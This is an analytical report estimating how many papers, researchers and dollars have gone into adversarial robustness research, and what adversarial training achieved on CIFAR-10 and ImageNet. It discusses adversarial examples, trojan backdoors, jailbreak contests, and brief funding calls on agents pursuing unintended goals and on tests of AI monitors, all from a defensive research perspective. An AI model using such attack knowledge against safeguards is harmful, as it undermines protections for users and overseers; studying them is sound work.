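Here *t<sub>i</sub>* measures how often word *i* appears in the paper, and is higher for words that few other papers use. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is large if the word is typical of papers on Carlini's list, and *b* is a constant. The continuation includes every paper that scores at least 40%.

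On papers it had not seen in training, the classifier scored a random paper from Carlini's list higher than a random paper from outside the list 99.8% of the time. But unrelated papers vastly outnumber relevant ones, so even a low error rate can produce many false entries. If the classifier screened 10,000 unrelated papers a month and wrongly accepted one in 200, it would add 50 false entries to a monthly list of about 240.

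Some of the classifier's mistakes are easy to spot. *Chameleon*, which is about hiding the websites that people visit through the Tor network, scored 89% in August 2026. Its title contains the words "robust defense", and vocabulary related to attacks is common in that subject too. *LongPIBench*, a test of prompt injection, scored 41% and was barely included in the list. Prompt injection was a small part of the literature from which the classifier learned.

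The scores also allow a rough estimate of how many entries are wrong. If a score of 70% means a paper has a 70% chance of belonging on the list, the sum of the scores is the expected number of papers that belong. The scores for the 226 papers from August 2026 add up to about 152, so about a third of that month's entries would be wrong. Removing a third of the whole continuation would lower the combined total from 16,503 to about 15,600.

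The classifier must also miss some papers that belong, and many of these are probably about language models. Judging by their titles, about 35 of the 100 highest-scoring papers from August 2026 deal with language models or systems built on them, such as AI agents. Among the 100 lowest-scoring papers on the list, about 55 do. If this pattern holds below the 40% threshold, the continuation leaves out a good deal of the newest work.

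These errors affect the monthly rate more than the total, because 83% of the entries come from Carlini's own list. About 16,000 is a reasonable round figure for papers on arXiv. It excludes papers that appeared only in journals or conference proceedings, and research that companies never published.

### Attacks and defences

Neither list separates attacks from defences. A rough sort, by title alone, of the first 100 papers that Waseda University lists for August 2026 gives almost equal numbers of each.

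| Main subject of the title | Papers |
|---|---|
| Attack | 39 |
| Defence, including methods for detecting attacks | 40 |
| Evaluation, survey or theory | 17 |
| Attack and defence together | 4 |

One attack paper, *AdvTiles*, is about clothing whose pattern hides the wearer from software that detects people. One defence paper, *CertVLA*, offers certified protection for robots that act on images and spoken or written instructions. One evaluation paper, *FraudBench*, tests models that assess financial risk.

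Some titles fit more than one group. *SRAP* is about altering photographs so that face-swapping software fails, which attacks the software but protects the person in the photograph. It counts as a defence here because the title describes it as one. Someone else sorting the same titles would probably move several of them. A different sample of 100 could also easily shift each of the two main figures by ten, so the difference between 39 and 40 is not meaningful.

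The sample is also biased, because the list puts the highest-scoring papers first, so the first 100 titles resemble the papers on Carlini's list more closely than the rest of the month's papers do. Even so, about ten of the 100 deal with backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that an attacker plants in a model, or with other tampering during training. About five more are on other subjects, such as stealing a model or detecting SQL injection. About 15 in total therefore fall outside a strict definition of adversarial examples, close to the 14 expected from the classifier's scores.

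The even split on arXiv and Zhang's finding that security conferences favour attack papers could both be correct if researchers write as many papers on defences as on attacks and reviewers prefer the attacks. Zhang looked at published papers that surveys had cited, whereas anyone whose work meets arXiv's basic standards can post it there. The arXiv sample gives no sign that researchers have stopped trying to build defences.

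Evaluation, surveys and theory together make up only about a sixth of the sample. That share understates the amount of testing, because papers that propose a defence normally test it too. Those tests are often not very demanding, though, and some people blame poor testing for the record of broken defences.

### Robustness as a share of safety research

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares research on different subjects, which a list of papers on one subject can't do. It uses a map of scientific research that groups papers into clusters based on which papers cite one another. The map draws on journals and several large databases as well as arXiv.

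They looked for clusters of papers on robustness, interpretability (the study of how models work inside), and reward learning (in which a model learns what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal). They first searched for clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained relevant keywords and at least half were about AI, which gave them 42. They read titles from each and kept 13. They then checked random samples of papers from those 13 and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

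| Area | Clusters | Papers | Share of the eight clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 33% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 27% |

The largest of the eight clusters had 4,406 papers, 29% of the total across all eight. It was almost entirely about adversarial examples, and Toner and Acharya judged 96% of its papers relevant to robustness. A second robustness cluster, with 967 papers, mixed adversarial examples with data poisoning and backdoors. The third, with 781 papers, was mostly about testing and verifying models.

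Counting only the papers that Toner and Acharya estimated to be relevant raises robustness's share to 44%, or about 5,640 papers, because the other clusters contained more unrelated work. The report gives two relevance estimates for one of the reward learning clusters, 81% and 56%. Using the lower estimates from its appendix raises robustness's share to 46%. Each relevance estimate could be off by about ten percentage points.

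These percentages probably overstate robustness's share of safety research as a whole. Toner and Acharya studied only three areas and warned that relevant papers were likely to be scattered across clusters they had left out. Reward learning is especially likely to be undercounted, since a paper on it may cite mostly ordinary work on robots or game-playing systems and be clustered with that work. Robustness was the most cohesive of the three areas. Papers on adversarial examples tend to cite the same few early works, which makes them easy to find by this method.

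The clusters contained almost no robustness papers from before 2014. Output rose slowly from about 2015, then sharply from around 2017. The United States and China both published many more papers each year between 2018 and 2020. The analysis used a version of the map from before August 2021, so it covers the years when research on image classifiers was growing fast and work on jailbreaks had hardly begun.

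Toner and Acharya found nearly 2,000 clusters that were mostly about AI, containing over 1.9 million papers. The eight safety clusters held about 0.8% of that number, and the three on robustness about 0.3%. Robustness therefore made up a large part of safety research, which was a very small field. They also suggested that adversarial examples might have become so prestigious that researchers neglected related problems. This is nearly the opposite of the argument that adversarial robustness itself was neglected.

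### Larger totals from a wider search

The highest count comes from the *Research Almanac*, ETO's online collection of statistics on English-language research. Its page on adversarial machine learning lists 8,984 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author in China, or 27% of the total, and 6,064 with an author in the United States, or 18%. Both figures imply a total of about 33,000. ETO is a CSET project and uses much the same databases as Toner and Acharya, so its count is not a fully independent check on their work.

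This count is twice the combined length of Carlini's list and its continuation, although it covers only six years. Journals and conferences account for some of the difference, because many of their papers never appear on arXiv. The subject is also broader, since adversarial machine learning normally includes poisoned training data and attempts to extract private information from a model, as well as altered inputs. The count might also include papers on generative adversarial networks because of their name, though these networks, which create images by training two networks against each other, usually have nothing to do with security. ETO cautions that errors and gaps in the databases it uses affect its numbers.

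ETO's total for AI safety is harder to compare with this one than it appears. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles from the United States for the same six years, or 21% of the total, and 6,772 from China, or 12%, so the total must be about 56,000. ETO's definition of safety research explicitly includes work on adversarial inputs and examples, so the 33,000 articles would seem to be part of the 56,000. In that case, adversarial machine learning would make up 59% of safety research.

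The count of safety articles does not include every article on adversarial machine learning. China has 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning but only 6,772 on safety, so at least 2,212 of its adversarial articles, or about a quarter, are not counted as safety research. India has 3,848 and 2,327, so at least 1,521, or about 40%, are not counted.

ETO's method of identifying safety research probably explains much of this. Staff at CSET labelled articles by hand, and ETO then trained a classifier to imitate their decisions, partly using keywords. Under the staff's guidelines, an article is less likely to count as safety research if it presents better benchmark scores as its main achievement, as many papers on adversarial training do. The guidelines also exclude the use of AI to detect intruders on computer networks, which often comes up in papers on adversarial attacks.

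Safety's share of all AI research depends on an equally rough estimate of the total. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up about 10% of AI research from 2019 to 2024, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety would then be almost 3% of the total, and adversarial machine learning about 1.7%.

ETO based its earlier figure of 2% on about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The increase to almost 3% comes partly from improvements to ETO's data and changes in how it classified articles between the two counts, as well as from growth in safety research.

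Trends differed widely between countries. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of papers on adversarial machine learning rose by 105% in China and 395% in India, but fell by 9% in the United States and 13% in Germany. The number of American papers on AI safety as a whole rose by 66% over the same period, so American researchers seem to have moved towards other safety problems.

Nine of the ten institutions that publish most on adversarial machine learning are Chinese, and the tenth is in Singapore. China also produced 32% of the most cited articles on the subject, compared with 26% for the United States, although the average American article has more citations. This matters for claims that the subject is neglected, because someone who follows only American research could think the whole subject was in decline.

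Companies publish little of this work. The ten companies with the most articles published 836, or about 2.5% of the total. Microsoft published the most, with 140, followed by Tencent with 128. The combined share is slightly lower if some of these companies wrote articles together. These figures exclude unpublished work.

Research on language models grew much faster than research on attacks. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, and the yearly number rose by 886%. None of the ten countries that publish most on adversarial machine learning increased their output on that subject at close to that rate. Many of the 130,000 articles apply language models to medicine, law or other subjects, so their growth doesn't directly measure the growth of capability research. The figures still suggest that robustness research didn't keep up with the technology it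 was meant to protect, even though the number of robustness papers increased.

### Nine safety papers in 2019

A classification published in 2026 produced very different results. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. NeurIPS 2026 is not included because it had not yet taken place. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four groups: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then sorted the safety papers by subject.

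The safety group had 2,328 papers, or 4.2%. Of these, 298 were on adversarial robustness, 286 on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and 199 on safeguards. Together these three subjects had 783 papers, about a third of the safety group. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657.

| Count | What it includes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini, to September 2025 | arXiv papers on adversarial examples | 13,697 |
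| Waseda University, September 2025 to August 2026 | arXiv papers that use similar words | 2,806 |
| Toner and Acharya, to 2021 | Three clusters on robustness | 6,154 |
| ETO, 2019 to 2024 | English-language articles on adversarial machine learning | About 33,000 |
| Conference classification, 2019 to 2026 | Safety papers on robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | 783 |

The conflict is clearest for 2019. The language model found nine papers on any safety topic among the 2,701 that the three conferences accepted that year. Carlini's list, which covers only adversarial examples, had passed 1,000 papers by that November.

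Carlini's figure had built up over several years, and most papers on arXiv never appear at one of these three conferences, but these differences explain only part of the gap. If only 500 of the papers on the list came out in 2019, and the three conferences accepted one in ten of them, that would still make 50 papers on adversarial examples, more than five times the number of safety papers on all subjects.

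Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differing definitions of safety. The classification's safety group covered only the risks of advanced AI and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and reliability had a separate group. A paper on whether small changes to a photograph can fool an image classifier fits more naturally under reliability, though ETO's definition would treat it as safety research. Carmon and colleagues' 2019 NeurIPS paper on unlabelled images, for example, could easily count as safety research under one definition but not the other.

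The language model did include some of this work, since adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it in 2023. But only 105 papers at the three conferences counted as safety papers from 2020 to 2022, so the model can have included only a small part of the research on image classifiers. The model was also given only titles and abstracts, so it could have classified two similar papers differently because only one abstract mentioned the dangers of advanced AI.

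The nine papers from 2019 don't show that adversarial robustness was neglected, because the count leaves out most of the work on it. This is true whether or not research on image classifiers counts as safety research. If it counts, safety research was much larger before 2020 than the conference figures suggest, and adversarial robustness was one of its biggest subjects. If it doesn't, safety research was tiny, but there are still thousands of papers on robustness.

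The more relevant figure for robustness is one AI article in sixty, since ETO's older 2% covers safety as a whole. One in sixty is a small share, but it amounts to thousands of papers a year.

The conference figures better show when researchers turned to the dangers of advanced AI. From 2019 to 2022, the three conferences accepted 114 safety papers, or 0.7% of the total. They accepted 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025, and the first two conferences of 2026 accepted 999, or 8.3% of their papers. This rise came after chatbots were in wide use, which fits the claim that work on their weaknesses started late. The timing also means that most of the total of about 16,000 papers cannot be evidence of a long effort against jailbreaks, because many of them cover other kinds of models and appeared before jailbreaks became a common subject.

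## How many researchers and how much money

Nobody seems to have published a total for how many people work on adversarial robustness or how much money has funded them. Counting the names on papers gives a rough estimate of the number of people. Money is harder to trace. Several funders have disclosed grants and programme budgets, but most of the funding probably came from ordinary university funds and company payrolls, where robustness is rarely a separate item.

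### How many people write the papers

An estimate of the number of active researchers, *N*, needs three figures:

$$N=\frac{P\,a}{k}$$

Here *P* is the number of papers a year, *a* is the average number of authors per paper, and *k* is the average number of these papers per author in a year. Anyone with at least one paper in the year counts as active.

The continuation of Carlini's list grows by about 2,900 papers a year. The first 100 papers it shows for August 2026 list 484 author names, an average of 4.8 per paper. One paper has a single author and another has 17. At that average, a year's papers list about 14,000 names, including many repeats.

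Repeated names give a clue to how often each author published. In the sample of 100 papers, 13 names appear twice. If all *N* authors in the field were equally likely to appear, a sample of *n* names would contain about *n*²/(2*N*) repeats, by the same reasoning as the birthday problem. With *n* = 484 and 13 repeats, *N* would be about 9,000, and each author would have about 1.6 papers a year.

This figure is uncertain because nine of the 13 people belong to two teams that each posted two papers that month. The true number could easily be half or twice as large. Prolific researchers are also more likely to appear twice, so the method undercounts people who contribute only occasionally.

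| Papers a year | Papers per author | Active researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,950 (if a third of the list's entries don't belong on it) | 3 | About 3,000 |
| 2,900 (the whole list) | 1.6 | About 9,000 |
| 5,500 (ETO's yearly average for adversarial machine learning, 2019 to 2024) | 1.6 | About 17,000 |

The last row uses ETO's broader definition and assumes that those papers have as many authors as the ones in the sample.

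Most of these people also do other work. If a paper takes six months to two years of combined work, the first two rows of the table correspond to 1,000 to 6,000 full-time jobs. At one year per paper, 9,000 authors would spend on average about a third of their time on the subject.

Judging by titles, about 45% of the August 2026 papers deal with language models or systems built on them, which would mean about 4,000 authors. The number must have been far smaller before 2023.

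### Why safety headcounts are much lower

Discussions of AI safety often use a much smaller figure. In a headcount from September 2025, technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 people worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The headcount is the sum of estimates for individual organisations, including 50 people at the UK's AISI, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Five organisations in its "AI security" category had 21 people in total.

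These figures mostly leave out academic work on adversarial machine learning, because the headcount covers organisations and research groups known for AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, has paid at least seven academics to study robustness as a way of making AI safer. The headcount includes none of their university groups. It also includes very few Chinese groups, although Chinese institutions publish more on adversarial machine learning than those of any other country.

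The headcount may be too low even for some of the groups it includes. It counts ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there estimated that 18 were working on technical safety.

Of the 2,328 safety papers found in the conference classification, only about 600 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder that its compilers tracked. In 2026 the share with such a link was 16%. Most people who publish on AI safety therefore work outside the organisations that a headcount of the field would normally include. This is probably even more true of robustness, which has a long history in computer security and image recognition.

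Even the lowest estimate for robustness, 1,000 full-time jobs, is larger than the headcount of 600 for all technical AI safety. Few people are counted in both figures, so using 600 as the size of the whole effort makes robustness look neglected largely because it leaves out most of the people working on it.

The smaller figure is still useful for estimating how many people study the newest models, because people at safety organisations are more likely to do this work and to have the access and computing power for it. Academics who alter small images, even in much larger numbers, do not replace people who can test a company's safeguards before release.

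### Government programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. Intel, which led one of GARD's teams with Georgia Tech, described their part as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. If DARPA spent $10 million in each of four years, GARD cost about $40 million, but this is only a guess because spending in a programme's last year may be unusually high or low.

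DARPA says it has invested more than $2 billion since 2018 in AI Next, its campaign to advance AI for national security. A $40 million programme would be about 2% of that.

DARPA, which ran GARD, wrote in budget documents that existing defences had proved brittle because researchers concentrated on individual attack methods and tested their work poorly. Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, said in 2024 that GARD had produced new algorithms, some with researchers at Google, and free tools for others to use. DARPA passed some of these to the Pentagon office in charge of adopting AI. The attacks Turek described included a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

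IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to look for backdoors, also called trojans, which an attacker activates with a secret trigger. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). Trojans fall outside a strict definition of adversarial examples, but the broader paper counts include many papers on them.

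TrojAI's final report has about 70 authors, and roughly half of them belonged to teams that tested the other teams' methods. This division of labour was unusual in a field where many defences failed because nobody had tested them hard enough. The testers kept some of their data secret so the other teams could not tune their methods to it. The programme also ran a public leaderboard, but it involved fewer outside researchers than Reese and colleagues had hoped.

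Trojans remained a hard problem even with good testing. Some detection methods looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights and worked best on small models. Others worked backwards to find the trigger, which was more successful but took much more computing. Methods developed for images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a trojan an unsolved problem, and they call large language models a security crisis because there are too many possible inputs for the older detection methods to search.

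GARD and TrojAI are American programmes, but most articles on adversarial machine learning have no American author, so much of the public money must have come from other countries. Ordinary grants from national science agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation and its counterparts in China and Europe, probably paid for more of the academic work than the two programmes did. These grants are harder to add up because a grant for "trustworthy machine learning" may pay for one paper on robustness and five on other topics.

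### Charitable grants

Open Philanthropy supported academic work on robustness as part of its programme on the risks of advanced AI. One grant provided $320,000 over three years to Robin Jia, then an early-career researcher, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2021). Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

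| Researcher | University | Amount | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
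| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

These eight grants add up to $2.4 million, about a quarter of what the Pentagon requested for GARD in a single year. The list is incomplete, because it omits support Xie received in January 2021. Raghunathan's grant at Carnegie Mellon and those to Kolter, Wagner and Jia each ran for three years at about $110,000 a year, enough to pay for a student or two but not much computing.

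Later sums were larger. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, and had money for substantially more if the applications were good enough. Five of the areas were grouped as adversarial machine learning and covered jailbreaks, backdoors, alternatives to adversarial training, ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and tests of the systems that monitor and restrict AI.

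If each of the 21 areas received the same amount, this group would get about $9.5 million. The two areas closest to robustness in the narrow sense, jailbreaks and alternatives to adversarial training, would together get $3.8 million. The group's share may have been larger, because Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites and four of those were in this group. But these were plans, and the actual grants may have been distributed differently.

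In the call, Open Philanthropy also asked for a different kind of research from the work on small images. It wanted research on inputs that lead AI agents to pursue goals their developers had clearly tried to prevent, especially inputs that might turn up in ordinary use without an attacker. It also wanted replacements for adversarial training, because that method had failed to produce agents that reliably avoided such goals.

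It separately gave FAR.AI $12 million to pass on as smaller grants. At least two of those grants funded work on attacks, one to build automated tools for testing language models and the other to make safety training harder to undo with jailbreaks.

In 2024 the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. One estimate puts its AI safety giving at about $400 million in 2025 and expects about $1 billion in 2026. The share that goes to robustness is unknown. Even a small share would be far more than the $2.4 million of the early grants, but most of the roughly 16,000 papers have already been written.

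### Prizes and company spending

Companies disclose little about what they spend on robustness, and prizes are the most visible part of that spending. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 19 public contests since September 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes for people who attack AI models. Participants held 8.5 million conversations with the models, so the prizes come to about 12 cents per conversation.

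A contest in November 2026 attracted 4,508 people, half the estimated number of researchers. Counts of papers and authors leave out nearly all of the work done by such participants. The work also costs far less than employing the same number of people, because most participants are paid nothing.

A single automated search can cost nearly as much as all these prizes. If an hour on an A100-class chip cost one dollar, OpenAI's 700,000-hour search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost $700,000.

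Safeguards also cost money to run. For every $1 billion a company spends running its models, safeguards like Anthropic's first practical classifiers would cost about $240 million, and safeguards like its newest ones would cost less than $10 million. At that scale, one company could have spent more on running its early classifiers than all the grants and prizes with known amounts combined.

Companies' internal spending is otherwise largely unknown, and a company might struggle to work out its own total because robustness work is mixed with other work. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful and also teaches it to refuse harmful requests. An engineer who bans the accounts of suspected attackers may work on ordinary fraud for the rest of the week. The same company could appear to spend very little on robustness or a great deal, depending on how an accountant divided up such work.

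### What the papers may have cost

Multiplying the number of papers by the average cost of a paper gives a rough estimate of the cost of published research. That average depends mainly on how much time people spend on a paper and what their time costs.

The grants give a rough range for the cost of a year's work by one researcher. Xie's $114,000 covered salaries and other costs for two graduate students, or about $57,000 each if it lasted a year. The three-year grants give a higher figure of about $110,000 a year, which allows for supervision, travel and some computing. If we assume that a paper takes between six months and two years of work in total across all its authors, it costs between about $30,000 (six months at the lower rate) and $220,000 (two years at the higher rate). A middle estimate is $80,000, for one year's work.

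| Papers | At $30,000 each | At $80,000 each | At $220,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 (one year of the continued list) | $87 million | $230 million | $640 million |
| 16,000 (all papers on arXiv) | $0.5 billion | $1.3 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 33,000 (ETO's wider count, 2019 to 2024) | $1 billion | $2.6 billion | $7.3 billion |

The research behind the arXiv papers has therefore cost an estimated $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion since the field took off in 2014. The estimate depends most on the assumed time per paper, which changes it by a factor of four. The cost of a year's work and the choice between the two larger counts each change it by a factor of about two.

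The estimate could be too high, because its prices come from American grants and a student's time costs less in many of the countries that now produce much of the research. But a grant seldom pays the professor's whole salary or the full cost of buildings and equipment, and the estimate leaves out companies' unpublished work, so it could also be too low.

At the middle estimate of $80,000 per paper, a three-year grant of $330,000 would pay for about four papers, which seems reasonable for a professor and one or two students. The total cost is harder to confirm. A $40 million GARD programme, the early robustness grants, an equal share of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and Gray Swan's prizes come to about $53 million, only 4% of the middle estimate for the papers on arXiv and 11% of the lowest.

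So either ordinary grants and university budgets paid for nearly all the research, or the estimate is too high. The first is more likely, because the known sums come from a few American organisations, while the papers come from all over the world. Even if the true cost were a tenth of the middle estimate, it would be about $130 million.

### Absolute and relative neglect

Thousands of people have worked in the field of robustness for years, and their work probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That is enough research for people to expect results.

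The figures are still consistent with relative neglect, since the leading developers each spend billions of dollars a year on research and computing. A company with a yearly budget of $5 billion would spend the middle estimate for all 16,000 papers in about three months, and the highest estimate in eight and a half months. The papers researchers now write in a year would cost less than 5% of that budget.

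This comparison exaggerates the gap. It sets cheap academic papers against the extremely expensive training of large models, and it leaves out what the companies training those models spend on safeguards. Comparing papers with papers avoids both problems, and the share is still small, at about one AI article in sixty.

Robustness research was probably shorter of computing power than of people. A grant of $110,000 a year pays for someone to think of a new defence and test it on small images, as thousands of researchers did, but not for training a large model on many times more data. The experiments on image classifiers suggest that robustness requires training on that scale. Until companies began to spend their own money on safeguards, few people working on robustness could have tried it.

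## What a decade of work on image classifiers achieved

The best-measured problem in the field is classifying CIFAR-10 images when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network scores 0% on this test. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a network from 2017 scores 44% and the current leader scores 74%. Nearly all the high scores come from adversarial training. Many defences of other kinds lost most or all of their claimed robustness when researchers tested them properly.

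### Adversarial training step by step

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues alternated between the two parts of adversarial training, attacking the network and adjusting its weights, like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images and shift every pixel value by a random amount of up to 8.
2. Calculate which direction increases the loss for each value, and move the value by 2 in that direction. If it is now more than 8 from the original, put it back at the limit.
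3. Repeat step 2 until each value has had seven moves.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, as in ordinary training.
5. Take another batch and attack the updated network.

One move of the attack is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big)$$

where α is the step of 2 and Π puts values back within the limit. Suppose a pixel value is 120, so it may range from 112 to 128, and the random shift takes it to 125. If a higher value increases the loss, the first move takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, so it stops at 128.

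Developers now commonly use ten moves, which makes a training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

The method depends on finding something close to the worst permitted change. To check that their attack did this, Mądry and colleagues ran it on individual images from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at different altered images but with similar losses, which suggested that other attacks that follow the gradient would not do much better. Later tests have supported this conclusion. Their network classified 45.8% of images correctly under their strongest attack in 2017 and 44.0% under AutoAttack, according to RobustBench.

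From the start, robustness needed larger networks as well as more computing. Networks trained on large one-step changes had no robustness to the multi-step attack. Small networks trained on the multi-step attack gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify unaltered images.

### From 44% to 74%

These entries mark the main steps on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
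|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Multi-step adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Additional unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Additional photographs and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2019 entry is Carmon and colleagues' network, which scored 62.5% in their own tests. Stronger attacks lowered that score by three percentage points, but most of the gain remained.

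Robust accuracy rose by 29.7 points in seven years, or about 4.2 points a year. The gain averaged 7.3 points a year up to 2020, but only 2.0 from then until 2024. Clean accuracy also rose, so developers did not achieve the extra robustness by accepting more mistakes on unaltered images.

Bunzel names a different leader, with a robust accuracy of 75.3% under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack lowered that to 73.1%, and RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known score. Bunzel also reports that in July 2026 the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

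A higher result exists outside it. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented at a 2025 conference, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 75.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.8% clean accuracy. This AutoAttack record is only 1.3 points above the 2024 one.

On ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable. The top model in Bunzel's comparison had 62.1% robust accuracy and 78.8% clean accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, had already reached 71.0% robust accuracy, 11.4 points above the previous best, by training a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images.

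To make this feasible, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then switched to full-size images and a three-step attack for a short final stage. In a trial with a smaller model, shrinking the images cut computing by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by two points.

The large model also beat earlier records by about 14 and 13 points when the size of a change was measured in two other ways, although its developers had not trained it for either. Robustness to one kind of change can therefore carry over to related kinds, but this has limits. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and that the worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

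### New ideas, more images and more computing

Comparing entries that use the same network design and no additional images is one way to isolate the effect of better training methods. Mądry and colleagues' network uses a design called WideResNet-34-10. By 2022, the best network of that design trained only on CIFAR-10's own images scored 58.0% on RobustBench, 14 points higher than theirs. The other 15.7 points of the rise to 73.7% came with more images and larger networks.

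No leaderboard entry has scored much higher without additional images. The 37 highest-ranked entries all used extra photographs or synthetic images, and the best one without either scored 58.1%. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported robust accuracy of 57.1% without extra photographs and 65.9% with them, using the same large network design.

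The division is not exact, because some of the better training methods also used more computing, and making useful synthetic images was itself a new idea. The quality of those images mattered as well as their number. A network trained with 100 million synthetic images in 2021 scored 63.4%, while one of the same design trained with 20 million better images in 2023 scored 67.3%.

The better images came from diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise. Researchers developed these models to generate images, not to make classifiers robust, so their usefulness here is an exception to the judgement by Hendrycks and his co-author that general progress in AI barely helps with robustness.

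Later gains came more from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues first raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6% by using a smaller network and more images, with about as much computing as the previous record holder in their comparison. More computing then raised it to 73.7%, providing more than two thirds of their total gain.

The 2025 record breaks down similarly. When Wu, Song and colleagues changed the type of network, robust accuracy rose from 71.1% to 71.3%. A larger version trained for five times as long reached 75.0%. The smaller version of the new network matched the old leader with a third as many parameters.

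Few university groups could pay for such experiments. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best models were often very large and came from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data to see what more computing would buy. With perfect synthetic images, the loss *L* in their main model follows

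$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The other symbols are constants determined by the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but *E* stays the same. In terms of robust accuracy, the curve levels off near 90%.

They estimated that getting there with current methods would take about 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Their own record took a little over 10<sup>21</sup>, so the estimate extrapolates to roughly a billion times more computing than they used for any of their results. The figure could be badly wrong, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the same chips would need about three years. The largest AI companies could manage that, but it would be an enormous expense for classifying tiny pictures.

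A limit of 90% would also mean that the record is closer to the best possible score than it looks. But it cannot explain all of the slowdown, because the distance to 90% shrank by about 19% a year from 2017 to 2020 and by only 9% a year from 2020 to 2024.

To find out why there might be a limit, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the team's best network. On average, the three people labelled about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would also have labelled correctly every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

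The team judged 727 of the altered images, about 7% of the test set, invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had produced something that looked like the wrong animal or vehicle. Yang and colleagues had found that photographs from different classes are much further apart than 8/255, but an altered photograph of a horse can look like a deer without matching any real photograph of one.

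Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.5% but does not narrow its gap with human performance. The average person scores 96.5% on the remaining images, and the gap is 17 points with or without the invalid ones.

This study was very small, used blurry 32-by-32 pictures, and tested only members of the research team. The attack was also designed to fool the network rather than people, so the 90.5% figure doesn't measure how well people would do against changes chosen to confuse them most.

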